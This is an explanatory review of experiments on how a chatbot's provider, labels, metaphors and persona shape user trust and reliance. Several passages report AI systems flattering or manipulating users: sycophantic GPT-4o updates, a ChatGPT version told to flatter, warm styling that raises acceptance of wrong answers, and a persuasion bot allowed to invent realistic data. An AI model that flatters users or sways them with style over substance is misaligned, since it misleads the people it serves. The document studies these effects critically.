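Hannig and colleagues tested whether people transfer trust from a university to its chatbot. If they do, the more people trust the university, the more they should trust its chatbot relative to ChatGPT. The study found no significant effect (*p* = 0.44). For each extra point of trust in the university, people trusted its chatbot 0.34 points more and ChatGPT 0.27 points more. The 95% interval for the difference between these figures runs from −0.10 to 0.23, so there may be some transfer that the survey was too small to detect.

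Trust in the university was associated with trust in its chatbot (0.34), but also with trust in ChatGPT (0.27), which the university had nothing to do with. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people are just more trusting in general. If they had asked only about the university's chatbot, they could easily have mistaken the 0.34 for trust carrying over from the university to its chatbot.

#### What the survey cannot show

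The researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the logo, so the survey can't show that the logo caused any of these differences. The chatbots also differed in other ways. ChatGPT had a permanent notice that it can make mistakes, while the university showed its warning only on the login page. ChatGPT could also search the web and accept uploaded files. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. The questionnaire always asked about the university's chatbot first, and the researchers recruited some participants through that chatbot's own landing page.

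Users had also chosen their chatbots. When Hannig and colleagues compared people who used only one of the two, the differences in privacy concerns and perceived hallucinations reappeared, but the difference in trust did not. With 70 and 217 people in these groups, the comparison would almost certainly have detected a difference of *d* = 0.7, so any difference in trust was probably smaller. Perhaps people who use only ChatGPT do so because they trust it. Rating two chatbots one after the other may also exaggerate their differences. An experiment could test whether the provider affects trust by giving everyone the same chatbot for the same tasks and showing the university's logo to a random half.

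### Changing only the provider

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran a similar experiment with nationalities instead of logos. In April 2026, 403 American adults read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Before talking to it, people rated the Chinese chatbot lower than the American one on benevolence and integrity (*d* = 0.26), but they rated the two almost identically on competence. They apparently treated the company's nationality as evidence of its intentions but not of its skill.

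The chatbot then argued for three rounds against each person's opinion on government surveillance or social media. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position, with no significant difference between the labels. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. People trusted the Chinese chatbot's good will less, but there was no sign that this made them harder to persuade.

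Liu and colleagues report that the label's effect on persuasion was equivalent to zero, but they set the limits for equivalence at a *d* of 0.28 in either direction. An effect of 0.25, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they showed people a chatbot's instructions, could therefore have counted as negligible. Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 people who failed to recall the chatbot's name or origin. The message counts imply that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group, so most of the exclusions may have come from the American group, which would have made the groups less comparable.

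Both companies in this experiment were fictional, so neither had a reputation. Users of a bird-identification app in *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) judged the app's integrity by the reputation of its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. They judged its ability by its popularity and their own experience with it.

In the Edinburgh student survey, Bouyzourn and Birch found a weak correlation (0.23) between ChatGPT's perceived reputation and trust in it. Reputation no longer predicted trust once their analysis included qualities such as expertise and ease of use. They suggest that users care more about how well ChatGPT works than about what others think of it. But if a good reputation increases trust by leading people to think ChatGPT is competent, adjusting for perceived competence hides that effect.

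### Announcing a purpose

A provider can also tell people what it wants a chatbot to achieve. Naomi Aoki's *An experimental study of public trust in AI chatbots in the public sector* (2020) tested the effect of stating a purpose in an online survey in Japan about a government's plan to answer citizens' questions with chatbots. People's initial trust was higher when the stated purpose would benefit citizens, for example through prompt or consistent answers. They trusted the chatbots less with questions about parental support than with questions about sorting waste. Because they were judging a plan, they might have changed their minds after using the chatbot.

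Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked people to judge short descriptions of companies that make AI (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*). Trust depended most on whether a company explained its technology clearly and whether it sought and used feedback from the public. Following national or international standards also helped. Technical performance mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their purposes. These findings are about trust in companies, and Hannig's survey suggests they may not apply to trust in those companies' chatbots.

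The clearest evidence that a declared objective can change behaviour comes from an experiment that involved no conversation. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), 610 Americans played customers who, like drivers at a garage, had a problem that only an expert could diagnose. An expert could use a cheap treatment that might not work and charge for the expensive one. Experts could let a language model set their prices and choose the treatment. Some could also choose the model's objective, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of expert and customer.

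When customers couldn't see the objectives of the experts' models and no rules prevented cheating, 53% chose an expert with a self-interested model, which tended to offer the lowest prices. When they could see the objectives, 11% did. The share who chose a model that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%, and customers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9 units.

In the fund experiment, by contrast, people followed the bank's chatbot just as much when they knew that the bank had an interest. Erlei's customers could compare several experts with different objectives, or reject them all. They could also trust the stated objectives, because the researchers had put them into the model's instructions. Unlike the bank's chatbot, the model had no chance to persuade customers.

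### What developers publish about their intentions

The companies behind the main chatbots now publish long statements of intent. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine human oversight. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, describes the behaviour the company wants from its models under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. These documents are partly for the models themselves. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and Microsoft intends a revised code to guide development from 2027. Publishing the documents also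 lets users, regulators and critics check whether the models behave as described.

Such a document is good evidence of how the developer says its model should behave. It is weaker evidence of how the model actually behaves, because training may not work as intended. Users may also learn little from it about the aims of another company that builds a chatbot on the model, such as a bank that wants to sell savings accounts.

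In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, these documents are available to anyone, but a user who never looks for them won't detect them. It is unclear how many people have heard of them. A survey to find out should include some invented titles, because people can remember things they have never seen, as some did with the label in the policy experiment.

There also seems to be no experiment that varies a developer's nonprofit status or safety commitments and measures trust in its chatbot. Liu's results suggest that such information would affect ratings of benevolence and integrity more than ability. But people might dismiss a company's praise of its own intentions because they can't verify it, whereas participants in Erlei's experiment could rely on the objectives.

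Researchers could test the effect of a published statement of intent by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly varying a short text about its developer. One group would read an accurate summary of the statement, and another would read a neutral text of the same length about the same company, so that the company's name could not explain any difference between the groups. To test the effect of nonprofit status, they would probably need to invent a company and describe it to some people as a charity and to others as a business. The chatbot should give some wrong answers, because a statement that raises trust could also lead people to accept more errors.

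If the statement changed trust by a *d* of 0.26, as Liu's label did, the experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the resulting effect on reliance could take about 4,000 if the link between trust and reliance were as weak as it was among the dermatologists.

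## Roles and metaphors given before the conversation

Providers often introduce a chatbot by its role instead of its aim. In an app store, for example, they might call it a coach, a tutor or a companion. The label gives the chatbot a persona without changing what it writes.

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how the label affects users' ratings. According to *assimilation* theory, people experience what they expect. Someone who reads that a chatbot is an expert will notice its good answers, excuse its bad ones and rate it highly. According to *contrast* theory, people judge by the gap between what they expected and what they got. The same person would hold the chatbot to an expert's standard and rate it lower than someone who expected a beginner would.

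Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, cite earlier evidence for both assimilation and contrast. People rated an interactive system higher if they had first seen a positive review of it, which fits assimilation. Users of Amazon's Alexa who came across its hidden jokes began to expect more of it and were then disappointed by its limits, which fits contrast.

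### A toddler or a shrewd executive

Khadpe and colleagues ran an early test of the two theories, with 260 people across two experiments. Participants planned a holiday by chatting with what they believed was a bot. Most first read that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person, which in the first experiment was a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no metaphor.

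The researchers chose these metaphors to vary warmth and competence, which psychologists consider the main dimensions on which people judge each other. Warmth roughly corresponds to benevolence in the theory of trust, and competence to ability. Other people had rated the toddler as warm but incompetent, the executive as competent but cold, the professional as both warm and competent, and the teenager as neither.

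The table compares the two high-competence metaphors with the two low-competence ones. The first row comes from a separate experiment, in which 80 people only read a description. The other rows come from the 112 people in the first experiment who read a metaphor and then used the agent. The effect sizes are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Average rating (1–5) | Low competence | High competence | *d*, high vs low |
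|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying the agent | 1.50 | 2.95 | 1.4 |
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 | 0.8 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 | −0.5 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 | −0.7 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 | −0.9 |

A competent-sounding metaphor attracted people before they used the agent but lowered their ratings afterwards. With 56 people in each column, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on willingness to keep using the agent runs from about −1.1 to −0.3.

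Khadpe and colleagues interpret this as contrast, which seems right, but even people who expected a competent agent were pleasantly surprised on average. They rated its usability 0.48 points higher after using it than they had predicted, compared with 1.61 points higher for those who expected an incompetent agent.

Warm metaphors increased people's interest in trying the agent (2.48, compared with 1.96 for cold metaphors) and their willingness to cooperate with it after use (4.23, compared with 3.85). People also wrote more to an agent with a warm metaphor (101 words per conversation, compared with 82). Warmth had no detectable effect on their willingness to keep using the agent.

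Khadpe and colleagues count the results for warmth as partial support for assimilation. But assimilation should also make people perceive the agent as warmer, and ratings of its warmth after use hardly differed (3.64 and 3.50). People who expected a cold agent had changed their minds after talking to it. The metaphor seems to have affected how people wanted to treat the agent more than how warm they found it.

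The second experiment compared five warm metaphors of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Willingness to keep using the agent fell from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the trained professional. The paper describes a steady decline, but only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others. Willingness to cooperate was lowest for the "middle schooler" (3.52) and higher for the professional (3.87), so it did not decline steadily. The toddler may be a special case, perhaps because people find the idea of a toddler booking flights funny.

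A company couldn't easily exploit this effect, because few people would try an agent described as a toddler. Interest in trying it averaged 1.63, compared with 3.35 for an agent described as a professional. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users by describing the agent as competent and then lowering their expectations at the start of the conversation, for example by having the agent mention it is still learning.

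#### The people behind the agent

The "bot" was one of five customer-service professionals. They did not know which metaphor a participant had read, so they could not adjust their behaviour to match it, and they often used prepared replies. This kept the bot's behaviour much the same in every group, but it also limits how far the results apply to current language models.

The human operators understood what people wanted and told them when the database lacked an answer. A language model may instead invent a convincing answer, and users who don't notice the error won't be disappointed by it. Expectations have also changed since 2020, when a bot that conversed as well as a human was a surprise however it was described. People now take fluent conversation for granted, and few would believe that a chatbot resembles a toddler. Finally, the agent was always competent at its task. If it had failed,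 a modest description might only have confirmed people's low opinion of it.

The experiments also measured neither trust nor reliance. Someone can enjoy using an agent and be willing to help it without believing its answers.

### Overselling real language models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran a similar test with real language models. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A landing page described either that model, a better one from the same company ("oversold") or a worse one ("undersold"). For example, some people used GPT-3.5 but read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms.

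Before the tasks, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people with an undersold model at 4.79 (*d* = 0.66). Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. This fits assimilation better than contrast. If people had judged the models only by how they compared with expectations, the undersold models should have been rated more favorably, as the toddler was.

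This result is less certain than it sounds. The main text reports how much ratings changed but no significance test for the gap that remained. It also describes the first questionnaire as coming before the landing page. The page could not have caused the initial difference in that order, so participants presumably saw the page first. However, the oversold group used worse models on average, because overselling requires a weaker model and underselling a stronger one. This makes any remaining advantage more impressive.

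The two studies may disagree because users interpret a chatbot's answers to fit its description when the mismatch is small, but react against a large mismatch. GPT-4 can pass for GPT-5, whereas an agent that compares hotel packages is obviously unlike a toddler. The second travel experiment fits this idea, since only the toddler clearly stood out, but this is an after-the-fact explanation.

The effect of a description may also depend on whether users can check it. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, reports that revealing how the messages were produced could disappoint users. A label such as "AI with interaction history" led them to expect more personalisation than some messages provided. Users can judge whether a message reflects their own history more easily than whether a model is "intelligent".

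Morabito and colleagues also found that, on the acronym task, the oversold group submitted answers about twice as close to the model's own wording as the undersold group did (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). People may rely more on a model they think is better, but the two groups were using different models on average, so the description may not be the only cause. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

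### Machines, tools and companions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining what a complex system does. The *physical stance* explains its behaviour by the causes that produce it, the *design stance* by what the system is for, and the *intentional stance* by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Suppose a chatbot suggests a day at the beach. From the physical stance, it calculated that "beach" was a likely next word. From the design stance, it is a program that generates suggestions, and a more specific request would get a better suggestion. From the intentional stance, it knows that you like swimming and wants you to enjoy yourself.

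For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each less than five minutes long, that portrayed language models as machines, tools or companions. The "machine" video explained how the models predict the next word. The "tool" video listed uses for them and gave tips on writing requests. The "companion" video presented them as social partners and said that talking to one was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

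The companion video goes well beyond Dennett's intentional stance. He thought it could be useful to treat even a chess computer as if it wanted to win, which doesn't require believing that it cares about anyone. The experiments are therefore better seen as a comparison of three popular messages about AI than as a test of his theory.

#### Effects on beliefs and trust

In November 2024, 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

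The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and of cognitive ones, such as reasoning and remembering, from 4.47 to 5.00. It did not affect ratings of bodily capacities. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. Still, 2.15 is close to the bottom of the scale, so most viewers probably didn't come away thinking that language models have feelings.

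Attributing more of a mind to language models was not associated with greater trust in them. Agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" averaged 4.77 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video (*d* ≈ 0.4). The averages for the machine group and the group without a video were in between.

However, the videos' closing lines may have contributed to this difference. The tool video ended on the importance of knowing how to use language models "to obtain reliable information", while the companion video ended on the importance of knowing "when we can trust them", which implies that sometimes we can't. The tool video's practical tips could also have raised trust by making people feel more capable. Its viewers were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get language models to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70).

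#### Effects on reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that saw none. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the government had completely banned diving there.

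The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. People in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time (*p* = 0.49).

Participants did rely less on answers that contradicted themselves, agreeing with 62% of them, compared with 85% of consistent answers. The drop was larger after the machine video, from 87% to 57%. The other three groups agreed with roughly 64% of the contradictory answers. Learning that a model only predicts words may have made people read more carefully, or made it easier to believe that a fluent answer could be nonsense.

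This looks like better calibration, but it could not help much in this experiment because the contradictory answers were right as often as the consistent ones. People reached the correct answer about 45% of the time with both kinds. A contradiction is probably a better warning sign in everyday use. The finding needs replication, because it comes from one experiment with about 150 people per group.

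People often over-relied on Theta, agreeing with about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, perhaps because the wrong answers often matched what they already believed. A general message about what language models are gives people no way to tell which answers are wrong. The videos also never mentioned Theta, so some viewers may not have applied the message to it.

The companion video had about the same effect on beliefs as it had nine months earlier, but using Theta weakened part of that effect. Viewers of this video who rated mental capacities after the questions rated cognitive capacities lower than those who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). Ratings of emotional capacities did not detectably fall. This slightly supports the guess that claims about a chatbot's motives outlast claims about its performance, which a factual quiz can test.

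### Human-like wording and a doctor's picture

The companion video combined human-like language with a robot character and claims about friendship. Human-like wording alone seems to have much less effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of fictional AI products, such as two personal assistants or two drones. One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms, for example as something that "knows" or "decides" things, and the other was described without such language.

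When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time. If the 4,985 choices are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 49.6% to 52.4%. Any general effect of such wording on trust must therefore be very small, at least for people who only read about a product.

The results varied by product. Human-like descriptions did better for personal assistants in both rounds of the study, but worse for drones in the first round. In their comments, many participants said they chose the product that would do less harm if it failed. The product's task seems to have mattered more to them than the verbs in its description.

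Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, measured both whether people took advice and how they rated it. They asked 494 Americans whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed to see a health professional or could treat himself. A mock symptom-checker app then recommended the opposite of whatever the participant had said. Its results screen showed a picture of a doctor, an AI icon or a company logo.

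| | Doctor | AI icon | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.51 |
| Followed the advice | 79% | 76% | 77% |

The trust ratings, from the scale by Jian and colleagues, were almost identical. With about 160 people in each group, the intervals rule out differences in trust much larger than a *d* of 0.2 in either direction. The result for behaviour is less precise. The doctor's picture could have reduced the share who followed the advice by as much as 7 percentage points or increased it by as much as 11.

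The participants noticed the pictures, since 97% remembered which one they saw. But nothing in the app said that a doctor had written or checked the advice, so people may have treated the picture as decoration. They also saw only a finished results screen and did not enter any symptoms. The study therefore shows that a stock photograph has little effect, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot presented as a doctor.

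People readily followed the app whatever it looked like. An expert panel had judged that self-care was enough, and 307 participants initially agreed. After the app told them to seek care, 77% of them changed their minds. Of the 34 people who were completely certain of their first answer, 19 switched. The dermatologists who classified skin lesions mostly resisted wrong advice, so expertise may protect people far more than changing the picture would. However, seeing a doctor about athlete's foot is harmless, and people might resist riskier advice.

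### Friends and servants

The assistant role is so common that users may hardly notice it. Researchers have tested a sharper contrast, between a chatbot that acts as a friend and one that acts as a servant. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students in Shanghai played an investment game with a chatbot called Tobi. In each of seven rounds, the students received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on Tobi's advice. The researchers fixed the results so that the investments lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

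Tobi introduced itself to half the students as a friend and spoke casually. To the others, it introduced itself as a servant, called them "Master" and spoke formally. Human operators acted out both roles from a script, so students saw the role in Tobi's behavior as well as in its introduction. The first investment comes closest to testing the label alone, since the students had seen little of the conversation by then.

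In that round, students invested 76 coins with the friend and 66 with the servant (*d* = 0.5), and in the second round they invested 82 and 69. Yet their trust ratings did not differ significantly in either round, and the servant's average rating was slightly higher both times. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a description changes ratings but not behaviour. Perhaps the friend's enthusiasm made the game feel less risky without making Tobi seem more reliable. There was also no neutral Tobi for comparison, so the difference in investment may have come from students disliking being called "Master" rather than from the friend's appeal.

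After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.6 for the servant, a significant difference. The fall in investments after that loss did not differ significantly between the roles, and neither did the later recovery in ratings or investments. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that the friend was better at "facilitating trust repair", for which it cites relatively stable investments as evidence.

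Students who invested more with the friend benefited because the researchers had chosen to make five of the seven rounds profitable. With worse advice, the same willingness to invest would have lost them more money.

A friendly role can also affect what people reveal. In interviews described in *Metaphors as Scaffolds* (2026), participants imagined a personal assistant as Dobby, the loyal house-elf from *Harry Potter*. They quickly came to trust him, and one said they would tell him about problems they couldn't discuss with anyone in real life. The participants' view changed when the interviewer introduced a "House Elf Association" that collected data. The role had led them to think about a loyal individual, although an institution would receive the information. This evidence comes from only a few interviews about an imaginary assistant.

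### Why some descriptions had effects and others did not

The effect of a description seems to depend less on its length than on whether it gives people a reason to change the particular judgement that the researchers measure. A few words about a toddler changed people's willingness to keep using an agent, while videos of several minutes left overall reliance on Theta unchanged. The companion video, which was about understanding and care, changed beliefs about mental capacities but not the use of factual answers. The machine video explained how a model can produce text without checking that it makes sense, and it changed responses to answers that made no sense. A picture of a doctor gives people no reason to think that an app's advice is better.

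Viewers of the tool video, which gave advice on getting useful answers, are an exception to this explanation. They expressed the most trust in language models but relied on Theta no more than anyone else. They may have trusted answers to their own well-written requests, whereas Theta's answers were already on the page.

Studies also often leave unclear whether a description changed people's expectations. Before people used the agent, Khadpe and colleagues asked them what they expected, and the metaphors had clearly changed their answers. Kopka and colleagues only checked whether people remembered the picture. Their null result could mean that the picture created no expectations, or that it created some and people ignored them when deciding. Only the second would count against assimilation.

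The effect of stakes is harder to assess because the stakes were low in all these studies. For example, participants did not take the holidays they planned, and the patient with itchy toes was fictional. A description can affect trust even when little is at stake, as in the trust game by Samson and Zaleskiewicz, where each token was worth a penny. Higher stakes might make people ignore a friendly label and check the answer, or rely on the label because they have no way to check. None of the experiments here varied the stakes while keeping the role and the task the same.

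The quality of the advice probably matters most when people can see it. Tobi's role made a significant difference to investments only in the first two rounds, after which students had results to go on. The gap between oversold and undersold models also narrowed as people used them. In the symptom-checker study, people saw one recommendation and never learned whether it was right. The doctor's picture should have been most likely to influence them under those conditions, but it had no detectable effect. The app gave people the name of a specific disease and advice on what to do about it, which may have been convincing enough without the picture.

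## Personality and warmth shown in the conversation

Designers usually make a chatbot's replies friendly by adding instructions to the *system prompt*, a text given to the model before the conversation and hidden from users, or by training the model further on examples of friendly replies. This gives the chatbot an *enacted* persona, which users experience in the replies themselves. Describing the chatbot to users as a friend doesn't change how it writes.

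Enacted personas are harder to study because people in different groups read different text. A chatbot told to be cheerful may also write less, leave out bad news or make more mistakes, and each of these could change people's trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), for example, 50 people did a task with ordinary ChatGPT and 50 with a version told to flatter them. The researchers excluded people whose flattering version began to put accuracy first. The two versions could therefore differ in accuracy as well as flattery, and comparing the groups can't separate the two effects.

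### Rewriting the same answers

Researchers have traditionally controlled a chatbot's personality by writing all its replies in advance. Rahman and Desai describe a study by Völkel and colleagues in which an extraverted, an introverted and a neutral chatbot gave identical information but differed in wordiness, emojis and how much they disclosed about themselves. Scripting gives researchers close control, but the chatbot can't respond freely to what people write.

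For their fact-checking experiment, Yazan and colleagues first generated neutral answers to six questions, some right and some wrong, and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also write to the chatbot, which replied freely in its assigned style, but almost 60% never did. Most therefore saw only the prepared answers, which differed in style but not in substance.

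Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened other websites, consulted another AI or wrote to the chatbot. But it made them more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong (*p* = 0.03). According to the statistical model, someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would accept a warm chatbot's wrong answer about 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 52% to 80%.

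The estimated effect of warmth was nearly the same for right answers as for wrong ones. By the same calculation, acceptance of right answers would rise from 50% to 66%. Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general. That would also explain why it had no detectable effect on accuracy in an experiment where half the answers were wrong. With a chatbot that is usually right, the extra agreement might even help, although a cheerful tone is not evidence that an answer is correct.

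The result is also fragile. It is one of several tests of warmth in the study, and the analysis adjusted for people's confidence, their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. People reported all three after seeing the answers, so warmth may have changed them. If it did, adjusting for them could hide or distort part of warmth's effect. Yazan and colleagues call the influence subconscious. Their main evidence is that only 7 of 199 people mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided, and 4 of those 7 held it against the chatbot.

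### Conversational style and false health information

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, written in a more conversational style for some people than for others. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

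People had more trust in the more conversational version. They were also less inclined to see it as mechanical and without judgement or feeling for others, a belief that Liao and Sundar call the "negative machine heuristic". The researchers conclude that conversational style raises trust by keeping this belief from coming to mind. The study randomly assigned the style but not the belief, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of style on trust. In the news release, Sundar says another possible reason is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question.

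The experiment also tested a tool for checking the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could continue, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no such tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half clicked when it was optional.

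People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so results from the optional button can't show how much checking itself lowered trust. The required button is a better test because everyone in that group had to click it. But all the answers were false, so neither version can show whether the tool helps people tell true answers from false ones.

Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't always help either. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers, but visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. The researchers suggest that people were satisfied with a single source that agreed with the chatbot.

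### A fundraiser with eight personalities

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people from the EU and the UK talk for three minutes to "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot that collected donations for a fictional wildlife charity. Each of Alex's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive tone, and rational or emotional arguments. Afterwards, people decided how much of a virtual €10 to give the charity.

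The table shows how each aspect changed people's ratings, in points on the questionnaire's scales. A dash means that the study detected no effect.

| | Trust | Competence | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, compared with optimistic | −0.22 | −0.37 | – |
| Rational, compared with emotional | – | +0.36 | – |
| Submissive, compared with authoritative | – | – | +0.21 (*p* = 0.05) |

People saw the least risk in chatbot versions that were optimistic and rational, and the most in versions that were pessimistic and rational. Perhaps a calm list of statistics reassures people when the news is good and alarms them when it is bad.

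Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (*p* = 0.07). If anything, people gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions (*p* = 0.05), although they trusted them less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. People's sympathy for the charity's cause, which the study calls "situational empathy", also didn't differ detectably between versions.

The donations show that a correlation between trust and behaviour can be misleading. Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with donating about €0.97 more, and each extra point of perceived competence with about €0.92 more. The pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence, so if these effects were causal, they should have collected about €0.55 less per person. They collected at least as much. People who already liked the idea of helping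 wildlife may have both given more and rated Alex more kindly. Lower trust may also have reduced donations, with the sad stories more than making up for it.

The second explanation is hard to rule out because Alex's instructions changed what it said as well as how it said it. The pessimistic versions were told to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones talked about success stories. Rational versions cited statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories. All of them could make up realistic data. Someone who gave more after reading about dying animals may have been responding to the animals' situation rather than to Alex's personality.

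The results for authority are the least informative. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified Alex's attitude and 74% its style of reasoning, but only 59% identified its level of authority. When Alex was meant to be both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter saw it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. A personality that users don't notice can still influence them, but a weak result is then little evidence of how they would respond to an obviously submissive chatbot.

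### How much personality, and whose

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o assistant. Its instructions set all of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to the same level, either low, medium or high. Trust averaged 5.30 out of 7 with the low version, 5.79 with the medium one and 5.52 with the high one.

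Rahman and Desai describe the results as an inverted U, in which people prefer a moderate personality to either extreme. The preference for the medium version over the low one is well supported. The medium version scored significantly higher on trust (*d* = 0.5) and on all five other ratings, including enjoyment and likeability. The evidence that people prefer the medium version to the high one is weaker, because it scored significantly higher only on likeability and perceived intelligence. The 0.27-point difference in trust could easily be due to chance.

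"Low" is also a misleading label, since low scores on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability describe an unfriendly, careless and anxious personality rather than a bland one. It would be surprising if people liked those qualities in a travel assistant. The study had no version without personality instructions, so it can't show whether adding a moderate personality to an ordinary chatbot makes people trust it more.

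The content could differ between groups here too, because the model wrote its own suggestions. Every participant had the same task, and conversations were about equally long in all three groups, but the medium version may have planned better trips. Better trips could explain its higher ratings for intelligence just as well as its personality could.

#### Matching the user

Some designers want to match a chatbot's personality to each user's, on the theory that people are attracted to others like themselves. The earlier studies that Rahman and Desai review had mixed results. In one, customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot's extraversion matched their own. In another, people disclosed more to a chatbot that was about as dominant as they were. But Katherine Isbister and Clifford Nass found that people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented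 theirs, and a study of a health assistant found no significant benefit from matching.

Rahman and Desai measured matching on all five traits at once. They scored each participant from 1 to 5 on every trait, and gave the low, medium and high chatbots scores of 1, 3 and 5. They then calculated

match = 1 − (distance between the two profiles) / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the five traits. Its largest possible value is √80, so the match runs from 0 to 1. A person who scores 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 for the other two traits is close to the average participant. Her scores differ from the medium chatbot's by 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is √3 ≈ 1.7 and the match is about 0.81. Her match is 0.63 with the high chatbot and 0.34 with the low one.

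People with a closer match trusted the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.29). But as the example shows, the match depends heavily on which version of the chatbot someone got. Nearly everyone would match the medium version best, so the correlation may only reflect that people liked that version. When Rahman and Desai adjusted for the version, the match explained little. For trust, they report one test that is just significant (*p* = 0.049) and another that is not (*p* = 0.08), and the match did not significantly improve predictions of the other ratings they tested.

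They also sorted participants into clusters and found that the "well-aligned" cluster gave the highest ratings. This comparison has the same problem, since 77% of that cluster had used the medium chatbot, and 98% of the worst-matched cluster had used the low one. A better test would measure people's personalities first and then randomly assign them a chatbot that does or doesn't resemble them, with equally pleasant chatbots in both groups.

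### Praise and agreement

Friendliness easily turns into flattery. OpenAI once withdrew a GPT-4o update that it found "overly flattering or agreeable". Researchers call this tendency to please users at the expense of truth *sycophancy*. A sycophantic chatbot can praise the user, agree with the user or do both, though doing both seems less effective than one might expect.

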